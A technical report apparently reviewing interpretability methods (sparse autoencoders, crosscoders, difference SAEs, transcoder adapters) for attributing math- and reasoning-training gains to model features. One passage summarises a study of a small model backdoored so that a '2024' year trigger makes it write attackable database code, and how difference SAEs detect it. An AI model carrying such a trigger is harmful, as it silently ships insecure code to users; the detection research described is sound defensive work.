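In Todd and colleagues' main experiment, the result depended strongly on which part of the vector they transferred. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" It answered 36.3 percent of 1,074 questions correctly and did well only when the answer fell within the same year. They then fine-tuned the model in two ways. One version, trained on the correct answers, reached 71.9 percent.

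The other version was trained without any answers. Llama represents the starting month and the number of months to add as positions on circles, like the hands of clocks with different periods. Todd and colleagues trained this version only to make those circles more regular at layer 18, and it reached 73.3 percent. Training on the answers had also made Llama's number circles more regular, so this change seemed a likely cause of the gain.

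To test this, Todd and colleagues ran the original model and copied in parts of the fine-tuned model's vector at layer 18, at the last token of each question. The answer is a single word, so text written by the model can't carry any of the effect. For the circle-trained version, the results were:

| Part copied into the original model | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3 | 0% |
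| The circles (14 directions) | 37.3 | 3% |
| 64 random directions | 37.2 | 2% |
| The direction that differs most between the models | 49.2 | 35% |
| The 16 directions that differ most | 68.9 | 88% |
| The 64 directions that differ most | 73.0 | 99% |

The last column is the insertion share, calculated from the accuracies. Todd and colleagues instead report that 16 directions recover about 94 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance (68.9 divided by 73.3). That figure includes what the original model could already do, so copying nothing would recover 50 percent by the same measure.

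The 16 directions mainly encode the sum of the starting month's number and the months to add. When Todd and colleagues set these directions to their average values for each sum, the original model reached 60.5 percent. Training the circles for the two separate numbers had evidently improved the model's representation of their sum, which produced the gain. Perhaps layer 18 is also too late for clearer representations of the two numbers to help, because the model has already begun to add them.

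Features that math training visibly strengthens may have a clear meaning yet carry almost none of the gain at the layer where a researcher tests them. The 99 percent figure is less informative than it looks because Todd and colleagues found the 64 directions by comparing the two models on the same questions they used for the test, and those directions capture the largest differences regardless of what they mean. The result shows that the useful change at layer 18 fits into 64 of 4,096 dimensions, but it doesn't identify the features involved.

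Such a small subspace is not always enough. In the line-break task, the original model's average error was 13.5 characters, and fine-tuning aimed at the character count reduced it to 7.3. Copying the three directions targeted in that training reduced the error only to 12.9. Copying the 16 directions that differed most raised it to 16.1, and copying 1,024 directions recovered only 68 percent of the improvement. A partial transfer can therefore make performance worse even when the complete transfer improves it.

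### Features moved between prompts

In *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Chen, Plaat and van Stein moved sparse autoencoder features between two runs of the same model. In one run, the prompt contained three worked examples with step-by-step solutions (chain of thought), and in the other it contained only the question. They used grade-school math problems from GSM8K and two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They changed features only at the last token of the prompt, in layer 2.

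They ranked features by how much their activations differed between the runs with and without worked examples, copied the top features' activations into the run without examples, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer. In the larger model, copying two features raised it by about 2.5 with one dictionary size and 3.2 with another. Copying up to 128 features reduced these gains to about 1.8 and 2.4. In the smaller model, copying features lowered the log-probability by as much as 8.

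An increase of 2.5 in log-probability multiplies the probability by about 12, assuming natural logarithms. That could be a change from 0.001 to 0.012 percent, which would leave accuracy at zero. The figures therefore can't be converted into a share of an accuracy gain.

The results for randomly chosen features are a bigger problem. In the larger model, these features often raised the log-probability more than the top-ranked ones did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features, but their editing method could also explain the result. They decoded the altered features and passed on the resulting vector without adding back the reconstruction error. If leaving out that error raised the log-probability by itself, random features would appear to help even when copying them changed almost nothing.

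Chen and colleagues also trained separate dictionaries for the two kinds of prompt. Feature 17 in one dictionary may be unrelated to feature 17 in the other, so copying activations between dictionaries by feature number could apply them to the wrong directions. The same problem can arise when comparing a base model with a math-trained model if each has its own dictionary. The edit formula requires one set of directions that applies to both models.

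## Features missing from a dictionary trained on the base model

The simplest way to get one set of directions for both models is to use a dictionary trained on the base model alone. Often no other dictionary is available. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a public release of sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models, six of which are base models. A researcher who trains Qwen3-8B-Base on math can therefore download a dictionary for the base model but not for the trained one. If the training introduced new directions, the downloaded dictionary may not contain them, and the estimate of the mediated share will be wrong in partly predictable ways.

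### Why a direction can be missing

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions that best rebuild the vectors in its training data, so it learns a direction only if that direction is common enough and strong enough in the data. If math training makes a model represent something new, the direction for it wasn't in the base model's vectors that the dictionary was trained on.

The dictionary can also miss directions that already exist in the base model. Suppose the base model represents whether it has checked a result, but so weakly that learning the direction would barely reduce the autoencoder's loss. If math training then makes the direction ten times stronger, it is a strengthened feature, but the base dictionary has no entry for it. Directions can also be missing because they are rarely active in the dictionary's training text. The dictionary in *SAEPO* was trained on general web text, where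 directions that are active only in long worked solutions would be scarce.

A dictionary trained on the base model is most likely to miss features that were nearly absent before math training strengthened them, and it is much better at covering features that were already common. A researcher who relies on it will therefore tend to find that math training only amplified existing features, whether or not that is true.

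Du and colleagues' dictionary has 12,288 directions. If any number of them could be active at once, some combination could rebuild almost any vector, including a direction that the dictionary lacks. But only 32 can be active at a time, and those also have to describe everything else at that token. If a new direction were random, its closest match in the dictionary would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. Real new directions are probably closer to old ones than that, since training starts from the base model's weights.

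The dictionary is also not unique. When Du and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same activations, the directions that grew most in one kind matched those in another with a cosine of about 0.30. This is well above the chance level of 0.05 but far from agreement, so a direction can be present in one dictionary and only roughly approximated in another.

### A new feature at 60 degrees to an old one

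Let x₀ and x₁ be the residual-stream vectors of the base model and the math-trained model at the same token of the same text. Subtracting one from the other cancels the decoder's constant and leaves

$$x_1 - x_0 = \sum_{f \in S} \Delta z_f\, d_f + \sum_{f \notin S} \Delta z_f\, d_f + \Delta e$$

S is the set of chosen features, Δz_f is the change in the activation of feature f, and Δe is the change in the reconstruction error. The equation holds exactly for any dictionary, and the dictionary's quality only affects how the difference is divided among the terms.

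A dictionary trained on the base model can mistake a new feature for a stronger old one. Suppose a dictionary in two dimensions has one feature, with direction d = (1, 0), and the encoder measures it by projecting the vector onto d. Math training does not change this feature but adds 2 units of a new direction n = (0.5, 0.87), at 60 degrees to d, so the vector changes by (1, 1.73). The old feature's measured strength rises by 1, half the strength of the new feature, and the remaining (0, 1.73) goes into the reconstruction error.

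Suppose that the later layers respond only to the new direction, in proportion to its strength, and that this response produces the entire 10-point gain in coding accuracy. Resetting the old feature subtracts (1, 0) from the vector, which lowers its projection onto n from 2 to 1.5. The reset therefore removes a quarter of the new feature's signal and 2.5 points of the gain, leaving the 7.5 points that run through the error.

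The estimated share of 25 percent is too high for the old feature, which contributed nothing. It is also far too low for strengthened features as a whole, because all of the gain ran through a direction that math training strengthened.

Suppose the later layers use the new direction only when its strength is at least 1.8. If the reset lowers that strength to 1.5, the whole gain disappears, and the old feature seems to account for 100 percent of the gain.

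In general, if the old feature truly changes by a and the new direction has strength b at an angle θ, the encoder measures a change of

$$\Delta z = a + b\cos\theta$$

in the old feature, and a vector of length b sin θ is left in the error. The sign of the bias depends on the angle:

| Angle | True change in the old feature | Strength of the new direction | Measured change in the old feature | Length left in the error |
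|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 90° | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 120° | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.73 |

At 90 degrees the measurement of the old feature is correct. At 120 degrees the new direction hides a real increase in the old feature's activation, so a researcher who selects features by their change in activation would leave it out. The bias for any single feature can therefore go either way. No selection rule can choose the new direction itself, because it isn't in the dictionary.

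A real dictionary would usually split a new direction among several old features. Some of these might be in the chosen set and others outside it, so the leakage affects both the first and second terms of the equation.

### Reporting the error as a separate part

One remedy is to measure the effect of all three terms in the equation instead of only the first. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that treating the reconstruction error as a separate component, called an error node, separates the contribution of interpretable features from what the dictionary hasn't captured.

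For a single layer, a researcher can run both models in parallel on the text written so far, as in the free-writing procedure, and return the math-trained model's vector to its base value one part at a time. An invented coding test might give these scores:

| Vector at the edited layer | Accuracy | Points lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited math-trained model | 50% | |
| Chosen features at base values | 46% | 4 |
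| All features at base values | 45% | 1 |
| All features and the error at base values | 42% | 3 |
| Unedited base model | 40% | 2 |

In the fourth row, the layer's whole output vector has its base value, so changes that training made in the earlier layers can't affect the answer through it. The model still scores 42 percent because its later layers keep their math-trained weights. Those weights account for the last 2 points of the gain, which no dictionary at this layer could explain.

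If the missing features act only through the error part, and nothing else in the error lowers accuracy, they account for at most 3 of the 10 points. The share of the gain that runs through strengthened features is then between 40 percent, if none of the error's effect comes from the missing features, and 70 percent, if all of it does. Reporting only the 40 percent would hide this range.

The bound depends on both conditions. The 60-degree example violates the first, because part of the new direction's effect appears under an old feature. If that feature is outside the chosen set, that part counts toward "other features", so 80 percent is a safer upper limit here. The second condition fails if missing features add 5 points through the error while an unrelated change in the error subtracts 2. The net effect would still be 3 points, and the bound would be too low.

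The error's measured effect also depends on the order of the steps, for the same reason that insertion and reset shares differ. Resetting the error first might remove 5 points instead of 3. A careful report would give the effect in both orders, with a random change of the same length as a control.

A small error part is more informative than a large one. If resetting the error barely changes accuracy in either order, whatever the dictionary lacks makes little net difference to the gain. A large error part doesn't prove that training created new features, because the error also contains information that the base model already had but the dictionary never reproduced, and math training may have changed some of it.

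### Base dictionaries on instruction-tuned models

Most tests of whether a base model's dictionary still works after further training concern instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and hold a conversation. Early tests in 2024 replaced vectors in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. A dictionary trained on the base model worsened predictions only slightly more than one trained on the chat version. The base dictionary also left somewhat more variance unexplained, which fits the idea that tuning had added some chat-specific features with little influence on the next token.

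In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained two dictionaries with identical settings, one on the base version and one on the instruction-tuned version, and inserted each into the instruction-tuned version at six depths. The two dictionaries behaved almost identically at layers 1 to 23. At layer 27, the deepest, the base dictionary raised the prediction error much more than the tuned one did, particularly on answers that the tuned model had generated.

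The base dictionary fails close to the output, where Du and colleagues found the largest changes in mean activation. At layer 20 of their 28-layer model, the largest change was about a quarter of its size at layer 27, and at layer 24 it was about half. The layers where reuse seems safe are mostly those with little change to measure. Layer 23 or 24 might be a reasonable compromise, although the results on dictionary reuse and activation changes come from different models and kinds of training.

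Kazei (2026) reports a lower figure in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Kazei applied the *Qwen-Scope* dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B-Base to the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, using 549 questions that the model had either refused or answered wrongly. The dictionary explained only 50 percent of the variance after the last layer, compared with 82 percent in an earlier check that used the output four layers before. A reconstruction figure from one layer may not hold at another, so researchers should measure it at the layer they edit.

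The 50 percent figure isn't necessarily due to instruction tuning. At the same depth, Du and colleagues' dictionary explained about 48 percent of the variance on their starting model, whose activations were part of its training data. Telling how much instruction tuning contributed would require the same measurement on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

Despite the poor reconstruction, the dictionary passed a causal test. Feature 2191 is active on every question the model refuses, and its direction promotes words such as "As", which typically open a refusal ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). Kazei added that direction once, just before the model began to answer, on 30 questions it normally got wrong. A push of about half the vector's own length changed the first word to a refusal opener in all 30 cases. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) likewise treats successful steering as confirmation that base dictionaries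 remain effective on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

These tests show that some base features still control behavior, but not that the dictionary is complete, or even that it has the best direction for that behavior. Kazei also searched directly for the direction that most increases the probability of a refusal opener, and found one with a cosine of 0.64 with feature 2191, an angle of about 50 degrees. On 201 other questions, a push of about a fifth of the vector's length changed the first word in 97 percent of cases with the optimized direction and in 64 percent with the feature. At about half the vector's length, both reached 100 percent. A direction that is only similar to the optimized one can therefore pass a steering test if the push is strong enough, but in a mediation estimate the researcher can't choose the size of the push.

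The same dictionary contained no comparable feature for confident wrong answers. Kazei searched all 32,768 features and found mostly ones for topics, phrasing and formatting, but warns that "absence of a dictionary feature is not absence of signal". The dictionary leaves half of the variance unexplained, and that half could contain such a signal.

### The test on models trained by reinforcement learning

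*SAEPO* is the closest match to the case in this report because it tests a dictionary trained on the base model on models after reinforcement learning on math and code. It runs identical solutions through Qwen3-1.7B-Base before and after the training, so differences in the text can't explain the results. Of the 1,000 features that fired most often in the base model, between 94.3 and 97.1 percent were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. The paper presents this overlap as support for using the same dictionary throughout training.

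A high overlap may be good enough for guiding the training, but it is weak evidence that the dictionary isn't missing any features. The overlap counts only the most frequent features in the dictionary, so a new direction could lower it only by disturbing existing features.

The reconstruction figures are less reassuring than the overlap. Based on the cosines reported earlier, the smallest possible share of the vector's squared length that the dictionary leaves out grew by around half on math and only slightly on code. The increase on math would be expected if training had added directions that the base dictionary lacks, though it could also come from old features taking on unusual values. The small increase on code is little evidence that a coding gain is safe to analyze with a base dictionary.

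### How a good average hides a missing feature

Reconstruction figures describe the whole vector, whereas the mediated share depends only on the part that training changed. Suppose a base vector has a squared length of 100, and the dictionary misses 10 of it, or 10 percent. Training then adds a change with a squared length of 1, at right angles to everything else, and the dictionary misses all of it. The unexplained part becomes 11 out of 101, or 10.9 percent. The reconstruction figure barely worsens, even though the dictionary captures none of the change that training added.

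A better measure is the fraction of the change that the dictionary fails to express:

$$u = \frac{\sum \|\Delta e\|^2}{\sum \|x_1 - x_0\|^2}$$

with both sums running over the tokens of the test text. Here u is 100 percent, and in the 60-degree example it is 75 percent. Some of Δe will be noise, because a TopK encoder can swap one feature for another when their activations are nearly tied. Applying small random changes to the base model's vectors would show how high u is when training has added nothing.

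Unexplained variance, the usual measure, can rise very little even when many of the active features change. In Du and colleagues' results, the overlap between the sets of active features fell from 1 to 0.716 between the base model and the end of training, which they describe as a turnover of about 28 percent. Unexplained variance rose by only 1.8 percentage points over the same period. Their dictionary was also trained on the later checkpoints, so these were not missing features.

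Averaging over tokens can hide a missing feature even more thoroughly. If the feature fires once in every 1,000 tokens and accounts for 10 percent of the variance at that token, leaving it out raises the average unexplained variance by about 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. But if each program comes with about 1,000 tokens of reasoning and code, the feature fires about once per problem. It might control whether a loop stops at the last item or one before it, in which case it could determine whether most of the programs pass their tests.

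The average prediction error has the same weakness. If losing that feature made the correct token 20 times less likely, the log-loss at that token would rise by about 3, but the average over 1,000 tokens would rise by only 0.003. Calculating u separately for the tokens where the two models prefer different continuations would help. The three-part accuracy test is better because it is scored on finished answers, so losing a rare feature counts as much as losing a common one if either loss spoils the program.

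### Testing with features known in advance

None of these checks can count the missing features, since nobody has a complete list of the features in a real model. A synthetic benchmark avoids this problem because the researcher chooses which features to put in it. In their abstract and introduction, Du and colleagues announce a benchmark with "features known by construction" to test whether reinforcement learning can create new features. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains how the benchmark works or reports any results from it. Their conclusion that reinforcement learning mainly draws out existing abilities therefore rests on their experiments with real models, where a rare or faint feature could still be missing from the dictionary.

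A researcher could benchmark the mediation estimate without reinforcement learning by recording the base model's vectors on coding problems, adding a known direction at some of the tokens, and passing the altered vectors through the base dictionary. Any change in an old feature's activation would be leakage from the added direction. With the simple encoder of the two-dimensional example, the old feature would receive 75 percent of the added direction's effect at an angle of 30 degrees, 25 percent at 60 degrees and 3 percent at 80 degrees. A real dictionary would give different numbers, which the researcher could use to judge how far to trust its estimates.

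Planting a direction in this way tests only how the dictionary divides up a change in the vector. The base model's later layers have never learned to use the planted direction, so adding it might leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it. To check the estimated share itself, a researcher would have to train a small model on a task that it can solve only by representing something new, such as a running count that the earlier training never required. The researcher would then know the true share, at least roughly, before applying the dictionary. If the base dictionary attributed most of that gain to old features, there would be little reason to trust its estimates for a real coding gain. Researchers could run the same test on dictionaries that also learn from the trained model, such as crosscoders.

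## Dictionaries that include what training added

Researchers have to train a dictionary on both the base model and the math-trained model for it to have a chance of learning the directions that math training added. The several methods for doing this use different criteria for a new or strengthened feature, and each can miss or mislabel some of the change.

### One dictionary for every checkpoint

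The simplest method pools vectors from the base model and the checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning, then trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on all of them. Du and colleagues' dictionary is of this kind. The training minimizes the total squared error over checkpoints t and tokens i,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \sum_i \|x_i^{(t)} - \hat{x}_i^{(t)}\|^2$$

with at most k features active at each token. Every checkpoint has the same encoder and the same directions, so a rise in activation identifies the strengthened features, as before. A feature that is almost never active in the base model but clearly active later is a candidate for a new one. The edit formula for resets and insertions works without any changes.

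A rare new feature may still get no direction, because dictionary training favors the directions that reduce the average error most. A direction reduces the error by roughly the fraction of tokens on which it is active times its squared strength on those tokens. Suppose a new feature appears only in the final checkpoint, where it is active on one token in 1,000 with a squared strength of 20. Learning it would reduce that checkpoint's average error by 0.02, but would reduce the average over 13 equally weighted checkpoints by only about 0.0015. Learning an old feature that is active on one token in 100 in every checkpoint, with a squared strength of 1, would reduce that average by 0.01. If only the base model and the final checkpoint were pooled, learning the new feature would also reduce the average error by 0.01.

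A pooled dictionary can also hide a change of direction. If training rotates a feature by 20 degrees, a single direction halfway between the old and new ones fits both models well, leaving only about 3 percent of the feature's squared length in the reconstruction error. The activation along that direction is the same before and after training, so the feature looks unchanged and the rotation appears only in that error.

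### Crosscoders

A crosscoder can represent such a rotation because it gives every feature two directions, one for each model. It takes the base model's vector x₀ and the math-trained model's vector x₁ at the same token of the same text, and computes a single activation for the pair:

$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{0} \cdot x_0 + e_j^{1} \cdot x_1 + b_j\right)$$

The vectors e are learned encoder weights, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two vectors from the same activations:

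$$\hat{x}_0 = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{0} + c^{0} \qquad\qquad \hat{x}_1 = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{1} + c^{1}$$

where c⁰ and c¹ are constants. The original training loss adds the two squared errors and a penalty, with strength μ, that keeps most features silent:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x_0 - \hat{x}_0\|^2 + \|x_1 - \hat{x}_1\|^2 + \mu \sum_j z_j\left(\|d_j^{0}\| + \|d_j^{1}\|\right)$$

Since both models have the same activation, a strengthened feature is one whose direction is longer in the trained model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with the ratio

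$$r_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{1}\| - \|d_j^{0}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{0}\|, \|d_j^{1}\|)}\right)$$

The ratio is 0.5 if the two directions are equally long and 1 if the base model's direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues call features with ratios between 0.4 and 0.6 shared, and treat those above 0.9 as specific to the trained model. Many strengthened features would fall between these groups. The feature in the earlier example, which grew from 0.6 to 1.4, has a ratio of about 0.79. It would have had to grow fivefold for its ratio to reach 0.9.

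Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, applied crosscoders with 32,768 features to three Qwen models and their DeepSeek-R1-Distill versions, which had learned by distillation to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The original and distilled models shared most features. Those most specific to the distilled models included features for doubting a step and for checking a calculation.

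Baek and Tegmark then zeroed features that often fired on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" and whose directions were longer in the distilled model. Zeroing them lowered the scores of those words in the distilled model but hardly changed the scores in the base model. This difference is partly due to how the features were selected, because removing a feature with a longer direction in the distilled model takes more out of that model.

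Baek and Tegmark's ratio is the trained model's length divided by the sum of the two lengths. It also equals 0.5 for shared features, but it is 0.70 instead of 0.79 for the example feature, so a threshold from one study doesn't apply to the other.

For a mediation estimate, the ratio also has a more serious problem. Training fits the lengths to all the text the crosscoder reads, including any code. A feature that is active only on code can therefore have a ratio near 1, and selecting it would break the rule that only math problems may decide the selection. One solution is to multiply the growth in length by the feature's mean activation on math problems:

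$$s_j = \bar{z}_j^{\,\text{math}} \left(\|d_j^{1}\| - \|d_j^{0}\|\right)$$

A feature that is inactive on math then scores zero. To reset the selected features in the math-trained model, a researcher subtracts z_j(d_j¹ − d_j⁰) for each one at every token. This also undoes any rotation from d_j⁰ to d_j¹, which the score does not measure.

### Shared features that look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways that the penalty in the original loss can make a shared feature look specific to the trained model.

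In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes the base model's direction. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, a strength of 0.5 in the base model and a strength of 1.5 in the trained model, and the penalty shortens each direction by 0.5. The base model's direction shrinks to 0 and the trained model's to 1, so the ratio rises from 0.83 to 1. Training strengthened the feature, but it now looks new, and its signal in the base model has moved into the reconstruction error.

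In latent decoupling, two features replace one shared feature. Both represent the same thing, but one has a direction only in the base model and the other only in the trained model. The loss is the same either way, because the two features rebuild the vectors just as well as the shared one would, and the penalty adds up the lengths of the two directions in both cases.

To detect these artifacts, Minder and colleagues check whether a feature that seems specific to the trained model also helps explain the base model's vectors. For each model, they find the scaling factor β that makes the feature's contribution best fit the model's vectors, then divide the base model's β by the trained model's. A result near 0 means the feature is specific to the trained model, and a result near 1 means it is equally present in both. Applying the same calculation to the reconstruction error reveals shrinkage,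 and applying it to the reconstructed vectors reveals decoupling.

A crosscoder trained with the original loss on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version had 3,176 features with ratios above 0.9, and most of them failed the check. Baek and Tegmark used the same kind of loss, so some of their distilled-only features may be artifacts too.

Minder and colleagues fix this with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the largest activations across a batch of tokens, after weighting each activation by the lengths of its feature's directions. Training then no longer favors shorter directions, and splitting a shared feature uses two of the kept activations instead of one. With BatchTopK, most of the features with ratios above 0.9 passed the check. Minder and colleagues also report similar effects in models trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning.

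BatchTopK has its own bias, toward shared features. For example, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over a new feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in the trained model alone. When Minder and colleagues set a separate limit on active features for each model, more features appeared specific to the chat model, but more of them resulted from decoupling.

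Neither crosscoder captured the whole effect of chat training. Minder and colleagues took the base model's vector at layer 13, replaced its reconstructed part with the chat model's, and passed the result through the chat model's later layers. This removed 59 percent of the difference in next-token probabilities over full responses, and 78 percent over nine tokens near the start. Replacing the reconstruction error instead removed slightly more of the difference over full responses but much less near the start. A program depends on the whole response, so the error could matter as much as the features for a coding gain.

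A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire in new places. A mediation estimate counts both as strengthened, so this doesn't affect the share. But even if features with ratios near 1 accounted for a high share, that would not show that reinforcement learning created new representations.

### Reserving features for the change

Crosscoders can also miss a small change because most of their reconstruction error comes from what the two models have in common. One solution is to set aside part of the dictionary for differences between the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder for comparing separately developed models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

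Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the idea to a model before and after fine-tuning. They reserve 80 percent of the features for differences, use BatchTopK, and add a loss for the change itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|(x_1 - x_0) - \sum_{j \in N} z_j\left(d_j^{1} - d_j^{0}\right)\right\|^2$$

N is the set of reserved features. This loss penalizes the part of the change that these features don't express, which is close to the numerator of u, defined earlier as the unexplained fraction of the change. Kassem and colleagues have each model answer 100,000 prompts, then run both models on both sets of answers as well as on ordinary text. Differences in what the models write can help the crosscoder find features, while each pair of vectors still comes from identical text.

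Because the loss makes the reserved features explain the whole change, the remaining features should have nearly the same direction in both models. A feature that training strengthened from 0.6 to 1.4 would then appear as a shared feature with a strength of 0.6 and a reserved one with a strength of 0.8. This simplifies a reset, which only has to remove the reserved feature. But the reserved feature would look new unless the researcher noticed that its direction matches the shared one.

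Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, such as learning false facts about baking or hinting at a secret word. They checked the top three reserved features in each model by steering with them and by reading the text that activated them most. In all ten models, at least one of these features matched the trained behavior. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded in six models, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded in four or five, as different passages of the paper give different counts.

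Many of the features also worked when used to steer the base model. For example, the steered base model endorsed the false claim that professional bakers recommend 450°F for cakes. A feature can therefore look specific to the trained model even though the base model's later layers already respond to its direction.

Methods designed to detect small differences may also report false ones. To check for this, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy of itself, and every ratio among the reserved features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test because the true change is zero at every token. For math training, a harder test would compare the base model with a version whose weights had changed without any improvement in accuracy.

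Narrow fine-tuning is also an easier case because one or two features usually explained the behavior, whereas a coding gain from math training might depend on hundreds of small changes.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on the difference

A difference SAE models only the change. For each token, a researcher subtracts the base model's vector from the trained model's and trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result:

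$$\Delta x = x_1 - x_0 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\Delta x - \widehat{\Delta x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

Here λ is the strength of the sparsity penalty. Everything the two models have in common cancels before the dictionary is trained, so the whole dictionary can be used to represent what training changed. This can matter a great deal because the difference can be a small share of the activation variance. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) found that it accounted for 0.6 to 5.3 percent, and generally more in later layers.

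Subtraction also discards each feature's starting level. A feature that rises from 0 to 0.8 and one that rises from 0.6 to 1.4 both appear as an addition of 0.8, so the dictionary can't show which one is new. It also can't distinguish weakening an old feature from adding its opposite. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to measure how strongly the base model's vectors already pointed in that direction. The dictionary may also combine two features into one if they always grow together.

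The decoder's constant also matters, because it no longer cancels. In a difference SAE, it contains a change that applies at every token, as does the difference between c⁰ and c¹ in a crosscoder. This part of the change isn't in any feature, so a mediation experiment should reset it separately.

Kumar compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M, a small model fine-tuned to have a backdoor. If the prompt gave the year as 2024, the model wrote database code that was open to attack, and if it gave 2023 the model was supposed to write safe code. Kumar scored each feature by how well it identified the 2024 prompts:

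$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

F₁ combines precision (the fraction of a feature's activations that occur on 2024 prompts) with recall (the fraction of 2024 prompts that activate it). At layer 18, the best difference feature scored 0.40. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 after one kind of fine-tuning and 0 after another.

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. A feature counted as active only on the 5 percent of prompts where it was strongest, but 20 percent of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore identify only a quarter of the prompts with the trigger, which gives an F₁ of 0.40. The test can't distinguish between difference SAEs that reach this limit, even if one is better.

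The crosscoder's score is low enough to suggest that something went wrong in training or scoring. The best of its 30,720 features scored 0.01 or less, but a feature unrelated to the year and active on 5 percent of the prompts would score about 0.08 by chance. Kumar trained both kinds of dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, about eight per feature, compared with 200 million tokens for Kassem and colleagues' smaller dictionaries. Kumar also trained the crosscoder with a sparsity penalty instead of BatchTopK, and acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

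The result shows that a difference SAE can isolate a change that appears whenever a particular trigger is present. Math training has no such trigger, and its effects probably vary more from one token to the next. Kumar only recorded when features were active and did not test whether removing them made the code safe, so the experiment does not estimate a mediated effect.

### Transcoder adapters

Pooled dictionaries, crosscoders and difference SAEs describe the vectors at a chosen layer. A transcoder adapter instead describes how training changed the computation that produces them. Besides its attention heads, each transformer layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, keep the base model's MLP in every layer and train a small sparse network T to supply what changed:

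$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{trained}}(x)$$

$$T(x) = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + b_{dec}$$

Each feature of the adapter detects a pattern in the MLP's input and adds a direction to its output. Setting a feature to zero removes its part of the change from training and leaves the base model's MLP intact. Zeroing a feature therefore resets it to its base value.

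Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The second model was distilled from 800,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 rather than trained by reinforcement learning, so the results show what the method can do but don't measure the effect of math rewards.

The adapter had 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, or about 229,000 in total. Its training loss had five parts:

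1. The next-token probabilities should match those of the distilled model.
2. The vectors after each layer should match too.
3. If the adapted model's vector goes into the distilled model's later layers, the output should still be right.
4. The same should hold when the distilled model's vector goes into the adapted model's later layers.
5. Few features should be active at once.

Without the third and fourth parts, the vectors still matched closely, but layers from the two models worked less well together. These parts make it less likely that the adapter matches the distilled model's output while computing it differently. The training text was about 380 million tokens of reasoning on math, code and science, written by another model, QwQ-32B. The adapted model's most likely next token differed from the distilled model's in 13.6 percent of cases with an average of 0.1 active features per layer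 and token, and in 9.2 percent with an average of 10. The base model's differed in 39.2 percent.

Hu and colleagues report that the adapters typically recovered 50 to 90 percent of the accuracy gain on four math and science tests. A similar gap remained when they retrained the entire MLPs on the same text instead. They conclude that the gap comes mainly from differences in the training text and not from the adapters' sparsity.

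The adapted model also has the distilled model's attention layers, so the 50 to 90 percent can't be read as the share mediated by the MLP changes. To test the attention layers alone, Hu and colleagues built a hybrid with the distilled model's attention and the base model's MLPs. It wrote short answers and gained only moderately on some of the math tests. But 31.6 percent of its answers broke down into repetitive text, compared with 0.2 percent for the distilled model. Some of its low accuracy may come from a mismatch between the two models' layers, so the attention changes could matter more than the hybrid's results suggest.

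### What the adapter features do

Hu and colleagues had a language model sort 7,000 of the features by the text that activated them and the words they promoted. About 48 percent looked like general language features, 37 percent responded to technical content in math, science or code, and 8.6 percent looked specific to reasoning models. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may have mostly added domain knowledge.

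The count is weak evidence for that, because one feature can have a much larger effect than another. The count also depends on the definition of reasoning. The instructions to the language model classed words such as "therefore" and "hence" as general language, and reserved the reasoning category for habits such as expressing doubt or checking an answer.

Hu and colleagues examined one of these habits, hesitation, in more detail. They selected 4,812 features that promote words such as "wait" or "hmm" and 811 that fire at fixed positions in the prompt's formatting. These 5,623 features make up about 2.4 percent of the adapter. The table shows how often the model wrote "wait" when they removed these features from the adapted model or added them to the hybrid.

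| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Adapted model | 5.5 |
| Without the hesitation-word features | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid | almost 0 |
| With the formatting features | 0.2 |
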